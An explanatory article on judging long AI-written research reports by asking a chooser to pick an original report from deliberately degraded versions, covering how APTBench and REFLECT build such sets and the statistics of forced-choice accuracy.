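# Judging long AI-written reports by selecting the original from deliberately degraded versions

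## Judging long reports when there is no answer key

Selection against degraded reports tests how well a language model or a person can tell a good long report from a worse one. The tester takes a strong report, called the original, has a language model write deliberately flawed versions of it, shuffles them all together and asks a chooser to pick the best. The original is the correct choice because the other versions were made to be worse. Researchers adopted this method because reports cannot be marked the way ordinary tests are, by comparing each answer with a key.

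### Deep research agents

These reports come mostly from deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web, read what they find and write a long report with citations in reply to a user's question. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product that works for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of online sources. *SearchArt* (2026) lists others, including Claude Research, Gemini Deep Research, Kimi-Researcher and Perplexity Deep Research.

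*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a deep research agent to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent repeats these steps until it has a pool of evidence $D$, then uses that pool and the user's question $q$ to write the report, $r = f(q, D)$. The hard part is usually reconciling sources that disagree, organizing the material sensibly and keeping the argument consistent over many pages, rather than finding a rare fact.

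### Why exact matching fails

Some research questions have an answer key. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, includes the question of which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 attended. The answer is Saratov State Agrarian University, and a program can mark a reply by comparing two strings of text. To make this comparison possible, the researchers cut each answer down to its final fact, put dates and numbers into one format, and removed answers that were still long or that named several things.

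When OpenAI launched its agent, it published results on tests with known answers. The model behind the agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and about 67% on GAIA. These scores measure how often the model reached an answer that somebody had already written down, so they are weak evidence of the quality of its reports.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, give an example of a complex question: how has remote work affected commercial real estate in large American cities, and what should investors do about it? One good report might go city by city. Another might go by type of property, from offices to shops to warehouses, and recommend a different strategy, without sharing a sentence with the first. Du and colleagues consider it "almost impossible" to establish a definitive "ground truth" for such questions.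 Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, point to time as a further difficulty. Many of their questions ask for the situation up to the day of the test, so the right content changes from month to month.

A report can also be good in one respect and poor in another. Du and colleagues separate four dimensions:

- comprehensiveness, meaning that the report covers the key areas and leaves out nothing important;
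- insight, meaning that it analyses causes, effects and trends in depth;
- instruction-following, meaning that it keeps to the topic and answers what the user asked;
- readability, meaning clear structure and fluent language.

They measure citations separately, which shows a trade-off between quantity and accuracy. In their 2025 tests, Google's agent averaged about 111 supported citations per task with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's averaged 31 with 90% accuracy. An investor who wants wide coverage and one who wants to rely on every footnote could reasonably disagree about which is better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a report can score well on overall quality even when some of its citations can't be verified.

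Experts can weigh all this by reading the reports, but this is slow. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes per report. In their own study, each of 50 questions had three experts and four reports, and the reading and scoring took 225 hours in total. Most evaluators therefore use an AI judge, according to the survey *Deep Research* (2025). An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models.

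### The judging formats

A judge, whether human or AI, can work in several formats, and evaluators often combine them. The real-estate question serves for all of them.

In pointwise scoring the judge reads one report by itself and gives it a score, say 8 out of 10. This is convenient, since ten reports need only ten readings and the scores sort themselves. It also tends to work badly with AI judges. Du and colleagues saw in early experiments that judges gave uniformly high marks to reports they read in isolation, which hid real differences. Wang and colleagues found that a single rating on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, leading models of 2025, as judges. Once a judge had formed a good overall impression it rarely went through the report in detail, so it missed errors. (Their own "pointwise" method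 is narrower: the judge looks for concrete errors, and the score depends on how many it finds. It still reads one report at a time.)

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two reports together, perhaps the one arranged by city and the one arranged by property type, and names the better one or declares a tie. The result doesn't show how much better the winner is. Comparing every report with every other also takes many comparisons, since four reports already make six pairs. A judge may also favour whichever report comes first. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of AI judges, addresses this by presenting each pair in both orders.

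Best-of-N selection means picking one winner from N candidates. The judge can look at all the real-estate reports at once and name the best, or it can score each one alone, after which a program takes the highest score. *Time to REFLECT* defines the direct version, but its best-of-N experiment uses scores. If $S(r)$ is the judge's score for a report, $r^*$ the original and $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ the flawed alternatives, the judge succeeds only when

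$$S(r^*) > \max(S(r_1), \ldots, S(r_k)).$$

A tie for first place therefore counts as a failure. This matters with judges that hand out the same high mark to everything.

Reference-based scoring compares a report with another that the evaluator already accepts as good. Du and colleagues have an AI judge score both, and then compute

$$\text{final score} = \frac{S(\text{report})}{S(\text{report}) + S(\text{reference})}.$$

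If the real-estate report earns 7 and the reference 8, the final score is 7/(7 + 8), or about 0.47. Equal reports get 0.5. Against a weaker reference that earned 5, the same report would get 0.58, so the score can only be interpreted relative to the reference used. A reference is also less strict than an answer key, because a report can differ from it and still be better. *ReportBench* (2025) uses published survey papers as references and derives from each one a question that the paper would answer.

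A rubric is a list of criteria against which the judge scores a report. For the real-estate question, Du and colleagues' sample rubric for comprehensiveness gives a weight of 0.20 to the effects on offices, retail and industrial space, 0.15 to trends in remote work, 0.15 to differences between cities, 0.10 to wider economic and social consequences, and the rest to other items. The comprehensiveness score is the weighted sum of the item scores, so 8 out of 10 on the property sectors contributes 1.6 points. Other rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues use nine for a question about the size of the American market for enterprise AI services, including whether the report gives a market size for both 2024 and 2025. A report can pass such an item even if its figures are wrong.

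### Selecting the original

All these formats describe how a judge gives an opinion, but they don't show whether the opinion is right. To check that, the evaluator needs at least one case where the answer is known in advance, and can create one by deliberately degrading a report.

Suppose that the evaluator has a strong report on remote work and real estate. A language model writes a version in which exact vacancy rates become "many" and "some". It writes another in which empty offices cause remote work when the original had it the other way round, and a third that drops the advice to investors. The original and the three degraded reports make up a choice set. Writing $Q(r)$ for the true quality of a report, the construction gives

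$$Q(r^*) > Q(r_i) \quad \text{for every degraded report } r_i.$$

The evaluator knows only that inequality. It does not give a value for $Q(r^*)$ or rank the degraded reports against each other. The original might misstate rents in Chicago, in which case the other versions probably misstate them too. *Time to REFLECT* states that its originals may contain errors. It requires only that the original lack the flaw added to the edited version, and it relies on the comparison to cancel out the faults that both share. The inequality holds only if the edit made the report worse, which the builders of a set have to check.

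A choice set therefore measures the chooser, not the system that wrote the report. A mediocre report can serve as the original if it can be made worse, so a chooser that picks it every time has not shown that it is good. Qin and colleagues took their originals from commercial agents, including those of Claude and Doubao, but their published scores rate the models that did the choosing, not the agents. Grading a new report still requires a judge working in one of the formats above, and the judge's results on choice sets are evidence of how far to trust it.

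### Three uses

The two main designs, APTBench and REFLECT, serve different purposes, and a third purpose is easy to confuse with both.

APTBench estimates the ability of base models. A base model is a language model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It can continue a passage, but it is poor at following instructions. Post-training then teaches it to do what users ask, producing the kind of model that people talk to. Developers would like to know during pre-training whether a model will later make a good agent, since changing its core abilities afterwards is expensive. Standard tests predict this poorly. Qin and colleagues point to six models whose base versions scored within about two points of one another on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but whose post-trained versions were 30 points apart on a test of repairing software.

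Base models cannot reliably write a report, which would be the obvious test, but they can complete a pattern. Qin and colleagues show the model two worked examples, each with a question, four reports and the letter of the best one. They then give it a new question, four new reports and the unfinished sentence "The best report is (", which the model completes with a letter. The researchers count this as a test of the ability to produce reports, but the format alone cannot justify inferring that a model can write good reports because it can recognise them.

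REFLECT tests AI judges that are already in use or soon will be. Testing an evaluation method, rather than the reports it evaluates, is called meta-evaluation. Testers usually measure how often a judge agrees with human preferences, but those show only which report people liked. When a report has been deliberately degraded, the tester knows the type and location of the flaw and can tell what the judge missed. *Time to REFLECT* applies the same idea to the record of an agent's searches and reasoning as well as to its final report.

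The third use is picking an output at run time. A system writes several reports on the real-estate question, and a judge decides which one the user receives. Nobody knows the right choice, and the candidates normally come from separate attempts, so one may have better data and another a clearer argument. *Time to REFLECT* imitates this situation by hiding each original among four to seven flawed alternatives. This test is probably simpler than the real task, because every alternative is a damaged copy of the original.

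### The word "pairwise"

The name "pairwise" fits only tests in which the judge directly compares two options, one sound and one flawed. The main published test on whole reports, in APTBench, has four options, the original and three degraded versions. REFLECT uses pairs, but in its main experiments the judge scores each version separately and passes if the original gets the higher score. "Selection against degraded reports" covers all of these tests, however many options there are and whether the judge compares them directly or scores them one by one.

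## How a set of degraded reports is built

To build a set of degraded reports, APTBench has a language model rewrite each report in full, adding several flaws, while REFLECT has the model change only one short passage. This difference affects how hard the flaws are to spot, how much checking a set needs, and how sure anyone can be that the original is the best option.

### From a question to four reports

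DeepResearch Bench, by Du and colleagues, contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, all written by experts. Qin and colleagues gave questions from this benchmark to commercial agents and kept the finished reports as the originals for their report test. This gave them 214 choice sets, 111 in English and 103 in Chinese, or about two for each task. They describe the agents as high-performing but report no separate check on the quality of each original.

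An unnamed language model then acts as the editor. It receives an original report and a prompt for one type of flaw: inaccuracy, faulty logic, poor readability or missing key points. The prompts for the first three share most of their wording. They require the editor to keep most of the content, include at least two flaws and match the original's length. The editor must also explain the flaws before it writes the flawed report, which leaves a record of what should be wrong with it.

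For each set, Qin and colleagues pick three of the four types of degradation at random and include one degraded report of each. If every type is equally likely to be left out, each appears in about three quarters of the sets, or roughly 160 of the 214. They place the original among the degraded reports to make four options. The order has to vary because judges prefer whichever option comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found this preference in every language and on every criterion it covered.

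Each set follows two solved examples, so the full prompt contains twelve complete reports. These questions are among the longest in APTBench. Qin and colleagues list them at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

### The four flaw types

Each prompt suggests several flaws for the editor to combine:

- Accuracy: replace specific data with words such as "many" or "some", make clear criteria unclear, or leave conclusions, explanations and definitions vague.
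- Logic: reverse cause and effect, introduce a contradiction, argue in a circle or from too few cases, or add evidence that has nothing to do with the conclusion.
- Readability: muddle the layout and paragraphing, add grammatical errors and typos, or leave technical terms unclear. (Qin and colleagues describe this as damage to two random sections, but their prompt asks for three paragraphs in the middle of the report.)
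- Missing key points: leave out things that the user asked for. If the user wants both the present situation and likely developments, for instance, the degraded report might cover only the present.

The name "accuracy" is misleading, since all the suggested flaws in that group make the report vaguer. If office vacancies rose from 11% to 19%, it is still true to say they rose "a lot". A chooser can therefore pick the original for its exact figures without checking whether any of them are right. Some of the degraded reports may still contain false statements, because the prompt allows flaws beyond the suggested ones.

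The prompt for missing key points gives the editor much more freedom. It lists key points from a rubric, probably the task-specific criteria that Du and colleagues use for scoring. The degraded report must deal with the same issues as the original, but the editor may delete large parts and write new material to fill the space. The instruction that the report "must not meet all the keypoints" could mean that it has to miss at least one point or that it has to miss every one. If the original already misses some, the editor is supposed to cover even fewer.

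The chooser is told to pick the report with the best "accuracy, readability and logic", with no mention of whether it does what the user asked. Yet about three quarters of the sets should contain a report whose main flaw is that it doesn't. The chooser can see the user's question, and the solved examples may hint that coverage counts. But a chooser that follows the instructions literally has no reason to reject a precise, clear and well-argued report that covers only half of the question.

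### Keeping the lengths equal

Many of these edits would normally shorten a report. Replacing a row of figures with "some" saves space, and dropping a key point can remove a whole section. The original would then tend to be the longest option, so a chooser could do well just by favoring long reports.

AI judges often prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people rated two responses as equal and the judge still picked one, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges on medical questions, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better in one of its question sets. Longer medical answers may also be better, so this figure alone doesn't prove a bias. The ties in *PRIMEAPE* are stronger evidence because people saw no difference in quality between the responses.

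Qin and colleagues deal with this by telling the editor to match the original's length and to add other content wherever a flaw shortens the text. It is unclear how well this worked, since language models are poor at writing to a set length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of exact lengths between 16 and 8,192 words. The proprietary models missed the target by 13% to 53% on average, and most models did worse on long texts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found the same pattern in three small open models, whose estimates of how much they had written also got worse as the text grew.

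Editing should be easier than this, because a model that copies out a 5,000-word report with a few changes will usually produce about 5,000 words. The length is probably most likely to change when the flaw is missing key points, since the model then writes more new text. Qin and colleagues don't report the lengths of their degraded reports.

A builder can check with a word count. If $L(r)$ is the length of a report, the deviation of a degraded report $r_i$ from the original $r^*$ is

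$$\frac{L(r_i) - L(r^*)}{L(r^*)}.$$

If the original has 5,000 words and the degraded report has 4,200, the length deviation is −800/5,000, or −16%. A builder who allowed at most 5% in either direction would send that report back to the editor.

Filler can get the count right, but it also changes the report in unplanned ways. A paragraph of generalities adds another flaw, and a useful extra fact partly makes up for the intended flaws.

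### Checking that the edit did its job

Qin and colleagues report that people validated their questions. They don't say who these people were, how many took part, whether they read all four reports in a set, how often they agreed or how many sets they rejected.

These details matter because editors make mistakes. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an earlier test in much the same way, but with shorter answers. They had GPT-4-Turbo write answers and then damage them in 22 ways, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Sometimes the model didn't keep to the flaw it was supposed to introduce. Sometimes it explained the flaw correctly but didn't put it into the text, so the explanations that Qin and colleagues ask for don't guarantee that the flaws are there.

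Doddapaneni and colleagues had people compare every damaged answer with its original and mark it as valid (the change should lower the score), invalid, or "score invariant" (the text had changed but was no worse). They kept the harmless changes as a separate control group to see whether judges would wrongly mark them down. In a choice set, a harmless change would make the answer key wrong, because two reports would be equally good but only one would count as correct.

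Rewriting a whole report can also introduce flaws that nobody asked for. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents of a few thousand tokens and then reverse the edit, which should have restored the starting text. After one round trip, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the starting text, and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, scored 30.3. Their tasks were harder than planting a flaw. One was to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merge them again. Still, the errors were few but often severe, and easy to miss.

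Telling the editor to change very little may not prevent this. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and found that the meaning shifted even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. The grammar correction reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. An editor told to damage only a report's readability could damage its logic in the same way.

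Most such accidents make the degraded report worse, so the original remains the right answer, but they make the flaw types less reliable. A chooser that rejects a "readability" report may have noticed the typos or an accidental contradiction. Such traces of the editing also affect what a correct choice shows about the chooser.

### REFLECT: one edit in one place

REFLECT is stricter about what the editor may touch. Its originals for the report test come from DR Tulu, a deep research agent, and from English answers to DeepResearch Bench questions. For each one, *Time to REFLECT* chooses a flaw type and a passage, and checks that the passage does not already contain that flaw. A language model then rewrites the passage. For a report, the edit is

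$$\tilde{r} = \mathrm{Edit}_\theta(r^*, f, d_f, \ell; p_f).$$

Here $r^*$ is the original report, $\tilde{r}$ is the degraded one, $f$ is the flaw type, $d_f$ is its definition in ordinary language, and $\ell$ is the place to edit. The editor, $\theta$, also gets a prompt $p_f$ written for that flaw type. The editor changes one passage of the original to introduce one flaw that fits the definition. The edit has to be local, plausible and minimal, meaning it stays inside the passage, reads naturally and changes no more than necessary.

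The builders store $f$ and $\ell$ with each pair, so they can also test whether a judge points to the right passage. APTBench's editor also describes the flaws it introduces, but these can be anywhere in the text.

REFLECT has 200 report pairs, spread over seven flaw types:

| Flaw type | What is wrong with the report | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | It skips an important part of the question or barely treats it | 28 |
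| Topical misalignment | It drifts into material that the user did not ask about | 30 |
| Citation groundedness | A citation is fake, wrongly numbered or does not support the claim | 26 |
| Evidence omission | An important claim lacks the evidence it needs | 28 |
| Fabrication | A statement is false or invented | 29 |
| Expression quality | The language is awkward, repetitive, wordy or ungrammatical | 30 |
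| Incoherence | The report contradicts itself, or its reasoning or structure breaks down | 29 |

Fabrication and bad citations are the main additions. APTBench's four prompts don't suggest either one, but APTBench has a separate set of questions about whether a web page supports a statement.

One fabrication edit, in a report on selenium-enriched crops, changes a single letter so that the report recommends spraying leaves with selenite instead of selenate, a different selenium compound. A citation edit in a report on asset allocation swaps source numbers 6 and 7, so that each claim cites the other's source. An incoherence edit swaps two recommendations about delivery routes. The original advises planners to use travel times that vary with the time of day if traffic is predictable, and travel times that vary with traffic flow if the fleet itself affects congestion.

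A judge needs different knowledge to catch each edit. It could catch the exchanged recommendations by understanding the terms in the sentence. It has to know the chemistry, or look it up, to catch the selenium edit. The swapped citations may be impossible to catch without opening the sources, and the swap introduces no error if each source supports both claims.

Software then removes pairs with no real change, broken formatting or text in another language. After that, two people with graduate-level training in language technology check every remaining pair independently. They confirm that the degraded report contains the flaw, that the original doesn't, and that the edit has caused no other serious problem. Their agreement was $\kappa = 0.86$. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

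$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agreed and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the pairs, a kappa of 0.86 means that they agreed on 93%.

This check is much better documented than APTBench's validation, but it is narrow. The checkers saw the edit highlighted and knew which flaw to expect. Their agreement shows that the flaw was there when they knew where to look, but not that a reader given the two reports without labels would prefer the original. The checkers were also specialists in language technology rather than plant nutrition or finance, so two of them could agree about selenite and both be wrong.

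### One passage, five edits

The following passage is invented, as are the city of Marlow and all the figures. Suppose that a user has asked how remote work has affected offices in Marlow and what investors should do. The original report includes these sentences:

> The office vacancy rate in Marlow rose from 11% in 2019 to 19% in 2024. Remote work caused most of the rise. Firms whose staff came in fewer than three days a week gave up about a third of their space when their leases ended. Most leases run for ten years, so vacancies will probably keep rising until 2029. Investors should avoid buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending before then.

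An accuracy edit in the style of APTBench removes the figures and weakens the advice:

> The office vacancy rate in Marlow has risen a good deal over the past several years. Remote work caused much of the rise, because firms whose staff did not come in very often gave up some of their space when their leases ended. Many leases run for a long time, so vacancies may keep rising for a while yet. Investors should perhaps be careful with buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending fairly soon.

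Everything in this version is true if the original is true, but an investor could do little with it.

A logic edit keeps the figures. It reverses cause and effect in the second sentence and gives advice that contradicts the forecast:

> The office vacancy rate in Marlow rose from 11% in 2019 to 19% in 2024. The rise caused most of the remote work, because firms that gave up about a third of their space when their leases ended then had staff come in fewer than three days a week. Most leases run for ten years, so vacancies will probably keep rising until 2029. Investors should buy buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending before then.

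The reversed sentence is plausible, since a firm with less space might well send people home. To see that it is wrong, a chooser has to compare it with the rest of the report or with background knowledge about the period.

A readability edit puts the sentences in a confusing order, adds errors and uses a technical term without explaining it:

> Investors should avoid buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending before 2029. Most leases runs for ten years, so vacancys will probably keep rising until then. The office vacancy rate in Marlow rose from 11% in 2019 to 19% in 2024. Remote work caused most of the negative net absorption: firms whose staff came in fewer then three days a week gave up about a third of there space at expiry.

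The content has survived, and a spelling checker could pick this version out.

For missing key points, the editor replaces most of the passage:

> The office vacancy rate in Marlow rose from 11% in 2019 to 19% in 2024, when it was 14% in the old centre and 23% in the business parks near the airport. The business parks date mainly from the 1990s, and most have large floors, few shops nearby and no rail station. The old centre has smaller buildings, and its offices are a short walk from the city's main station.

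This version omits remote work and the advice to investors. But it is precise, clear and consistent, so a chooser that considers only accuracy, readability and logic might rate it as highly as the original. It also adds claims about Marlow that might be false. All four versions are between 72 and 75 words long, and the original has 72, so a chooser can't identify the original by its length.

An edit in the style of REFLECT would leave the first three sentences as they were and change one word in the last:

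> Investors should avoid buildings whose main tenant has a lease ending after then.

The advice now contradicts the forecast, because the buildings at risk are those whose leases end while vacancies are still rising. The altered sentence is fluent and, by itself, about as plausible as the original. A judge can find the flaw only by reading that sentence together with the one before it, and in a full report would have to pick out the pair from several thousand words.

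### Severity, realism, cost and certainty

APTBench's flaws are generally more severe than REFLECT's. Most of its degraded reports contain at least two flaws, and the version with missing key points can differ from the original throughout. Some of REFLECT's flaws are tiny. One expression edit changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a sensible reader could give both versions the same mark. In REFLECT's main test, such a tie counts as a failure. The best base model picked the original in about 95% of APTBench's English sets, while the best judge passed 47.5% of REFLECT's report pairs, but the formats differ too much to attribute the whole gap to severity.

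*Time to REFLECT* has better grounds for calling its flaws realistic, because it took flaw types from earlier research and compared them with failures in reports that agents had actually produced. Qin and colleagues report no such comparison. But an edit can introduce a realistic type of flaw and still do an unrealistic amount of damage. One real report in *Time to REFLECT*, on Canada's policy towards autonomous weapons, begins sensibly and ends in long strings of repeated words, a far more severe failure of expression than a missing "s". Another real report was supposed to compare development in Europe, Asia and the Americas, but it spent almost all its space on West Germany and Japan. APTBench's missing-key-points edit could reproduce that failure, but an edit to one passage could not. The small edits look most natural when they imitate fabrication. For example, an agent writing about fruit-fly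 genes named the wrong one of two similar molecules, much as the selenium edit does.

Most of the work is in the checking. APTBench's 214 sets contain 642 degraded reports, which a language model can write without supervision. With the originals, there are 856 reports to read. Du and colleagues allow 30 to 60 minutes for a thorough review, so one person would need between 428 and 856 hours. Highlighting the changes would speed up checking for the three types that keep most of the text, but it would help less with missing key points, where much of the text is new. REFLECT's checkers consider one highlighted passage in each pair, which makes it practical for two people to check them all. However, this makes the test narrower, since most large failures don't fit in one passage.

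Severe flaws make it more likely that the original is better, but APTBench partly offsets this advantage by rewriting more freely and reporting little about its checks. If the original contains an unnoticed contradiction, a REFLECT edit elsewhere leaves it in both versions. APTBench's missing-key-points rewrite might delete it, making the degraded report more logical than the original.

Larger sets also give errors more chances to get in. Suppose that 5% of edits fail to make a report worse, and that these failures are independent of one another. In a set with one degraded report, the original is clearly best 95% of the time. With three degraded reports, all three edits have to work, and the probability is

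$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857.$$

About one set in seven would then contain a rival at least as good as the original. The 5% is only an illustration, since neither project reports how many faulty edits remained after checking. A builder could estimate the rate by giving a sample of the finished sets to subject experts without telling them which report is the original.

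## What a selection score means: chance, sample size and the number of options

A selection score is the percentage of choice sets in which the chooser picks the original. Its meaning depends on how many reports each set contains, how many sets there are, and how the tester treats ties. Psychologists worked out most of the relevant mathematics for forced-choice experiments, in which a person might hear four bursts of noise and have to say which one also contained a faint tone.

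### Chance and the correction for guessing

A chooser that picks at random from $m$ options finds the original with probability $1/m$, which is 50% for a pair and 25% for a set of four. A score of 55% is therefore close to guessing on pairs and well above it on sets of four. The usual correction for guessing puts both on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

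Here $p$ is the share of correct choices. The formula assumes that the chooser recognizes the original in a share $k$ of the sets and guesses at random in the rest, so $p = k + (1-k)/m$. A score of 55% gives $k = 0.10$ on pairs and $k = 0.40$ on sets of four, and a score of 95% on sets of four gives $k = 0.93$.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that a chooser either knows the answer or knows nothing. Suppose a chooser always rejects the report with typos and the one with vague figures, but can't tell the original from the one with a reversed argument. It never recognizes the original, but it will be right half the time by guessing between the last two. The formula then gives $k = 1/3$, as if the chooser had recognized the original in a third of the sets.

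### From two options to four

Signal detection theory assumes instead that each report gives the chooser an impression of its quality, and that the chooser picks the report that seems best. The impressions are noisy, so the chooser sometimes picks a degraded report. In the simplest version, the noise is normally distributed, has the same spread for every report and is independent between reports. The average impression of the original lies $d'$ ("d-prime") standard deviations above that of a degraded report, so a chooser with $d' = 0$ can't tell them apart.

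With two reports, the original wins if its impression minus the other's is above zero. That difference is also normal, with mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For $d' = 1$ this is 0.76.

With $m$ reports, the original has to beat all $m-1$ others. If its impression is $x$, each degraded report falls below it with probability $\Phi(x)$, and all of them do with probability $\Phi(x)^{m-1}$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

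$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $d' = 1$ and four reports, the result is about 0.55. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, solved this equation for $d'$ at each percentage correct, because the standard table was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, confirmed their values and added a shortcut. For four options it is $\Phi((d' - 0.839)/1.255)$, which is never off by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

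Multiplying the original's 0.76 chance of winning each of its three contests gives $0.76^3 \approx 0.44$, which is too low for the four-way figure. The three contests share the same original, so it tends to win all of them when it makes a strong impression and lose several when it makes a weak one.

The psychologist Duncan Luce's Choice Axiom of 1959 gives a different formula. It implies that each option has a fixed strength and that people choose options in proportion to their strengths. If each degraded report has strength 1 and the original has strength $v$, the original is chosen from a pair with probability $v/(v+1)$ and from a set of $m$ reports with probability $v/(v+m-1)$. A two-way accuracy of 0.76 means that $v$ is about 3.17, so the four-way accuracy is $3.17/6.17$, or 0.51. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*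 that economists still use this rule widely, under the name multinomial logit model.

The table shows what the two theories predict for choosers with the same accuracy on pairs.

| $d'$ | Two options | Four, normal noise | Four, Luce's rule | Eight, normal noise | Eight, Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 60% | 35% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| 1.00 | 76% | 55% | 51% | 39% | 31% |
| 2.92 | 98% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 88% |

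Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains why the two models differ. The model with normal noise comes from L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work. Luce's rule also fits Thurstone's general scheme, in which the option with the highest noisy impression wins, but only if the noise follows a double exponential distribution. This distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal one, so very favorable impressions are more common. This hardly matters for pairs, because the choice depends only on the difference between two impressions, and the differences have almost the same distribution in both models. In larger sets, the original has to beat the best of several degraded reports, and the longer upper tail makes that harder.

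Neither theory is obviously right for language models reading reports, and both calculations treat all degraded reports as equally hard to reject. But under both, accuracy falls as options are added, even if the chooser's ability stays the same. *Time to REFLECT* finds that judges do worse when they must pick the original from a group than when they score single pairs, and concludes that their scores are less reliable for selection. But a judge with $d' = 1$ would drop from 76% on pairs to 39% on groups of eight even if its scores were no noisier.

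The correction for guessing doesn't solve this problem. For the chooser with $d' = 1$, it gives 0.52 on pairs and 0.40 on sets of four. Converting both scores to $d'$ is a better way to compare them, if the assumptions hold. The R function described in psyphy's manual page *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* makes this conversion, assuming independence and a chooser that doesn't favor any position.

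More options make each question a little more informative. According to *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)*, a four-way test is slightly more powerful than a two-way or three-way test at the same $d'$. But a four-way question takes twice as much reading as a pair, which matters when the reports are long. A rough calculation at $d' = 1$ suggests that, for the same number of reports read, pairs separate the chooser from chance about as well as four-way questions do.

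### The hardest flaw sets the limit

Some flaws are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a chooser gives each report a score and picks the highest. In pairwise comparisons, it prefers the original to the report with typos 99% of the time, to the vague report 95% of the time, and to the report with faulty logic 70% of the time. When choosing among all four reports, it fails if any degraded report scores at least as high as the original.

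The three failures have probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. The chance that at least one happens can't be smaller than the largest of these. Nor can it exceed their sum, 0.36, which it reaches only if no two failures ever happen together. This upper limit is called the union bound. Four-way accuracy therefore lies between 0.64 and 0.70, or in general

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i p_i,$$

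where $p_i$ is the accuracy on pairs for flaw $i$. This doesn't depend on normal noise or on Luce's rule. It does require that a report's score stay the same whatever else is in the set, which is true of pointwise scoring but not necessarily of a model that reads all four reports together.

If this chooser became perfect at spotting typos and vagueness, its four-way accuracy would rise by at most six points, to 0.70. If its accuracy on logic instead rose from 0.70 to 0.90, its four-way accuracy would rise to between 0.84 and 0.90. A second chooser that was good at logic and bad at noticing vagueness could have the same four-way accuracy as the first.

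APTBench adds a complication, because each set leaves out one of the four flaw types. Take a chooser that is blind to one type, perfect on the other three, and guesses among the reports it can't tell apart. If all types are equally likely to be left out, it picks the original every time in the quarter of sets without its blind spot, and half the time in the rest:

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

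The expected score is about 42% with two blind spots and about 31% with three. It doesn't depend on which types the chooser misses, so a total of about 62% could come from a chooser that never notices missing key points, one that never notices bad logic, or one that is mediocre at everything.

Qin and colleagues publish one total for each language. Counting which degraded report a model picked when it was wrong would help to separate these cases, at least for models with middling scores. A model with 55% accuracy on 110 questions makes about 50 wrong choices, but one with 95% accuracy makes only five or six, too few to say much about four types of flaw.

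### How much of a score is luck

Qin and colleagues list 111 English choice sets, but their English scores are all multiples of 1/110, so 110 is probably the number they scored. They have each model give its most probable answer, which means that running the test again should produce nearly the same score. The luck lies in which questions the test happens to contain. If they are a random sample of the questions it might have contained, the standard error of a score is

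$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

with $n$ the number of questions. The table gives the results for $n = 110$. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better near 100% than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

| Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed between two models near this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.5 points | 27% to 44% | about 13 points |
| 55% | 4.7 points | 46% to 64% | about 13 points |
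| 95% | 2.1 points | 89% to 98% | about 6 points |

A chooser that only guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%, so a score of 35% is some evidence of ability. The evidence is weaker if 35% is the best result among a dozen weak models, since one of them may have scored that high by chance.

The last column treats the two models' results as independent. The standard error of the gap is then

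$$\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2},$$

and the gap has to be about twice that size. Models at 35%, 55% and 95% clearly differ from each other. Models at 50% and 60% might not. The two best base models in English scored 90.0% and 94.5%, a difference of five questions, which is too small to rank them by this test. At around 55%, it would take about 760 questions for a five-point gap to exceed the margin of error. The difference between the four-way predictions of Luce's rule and normal noise is about four points, so a set of this size couldn't settle that question either.

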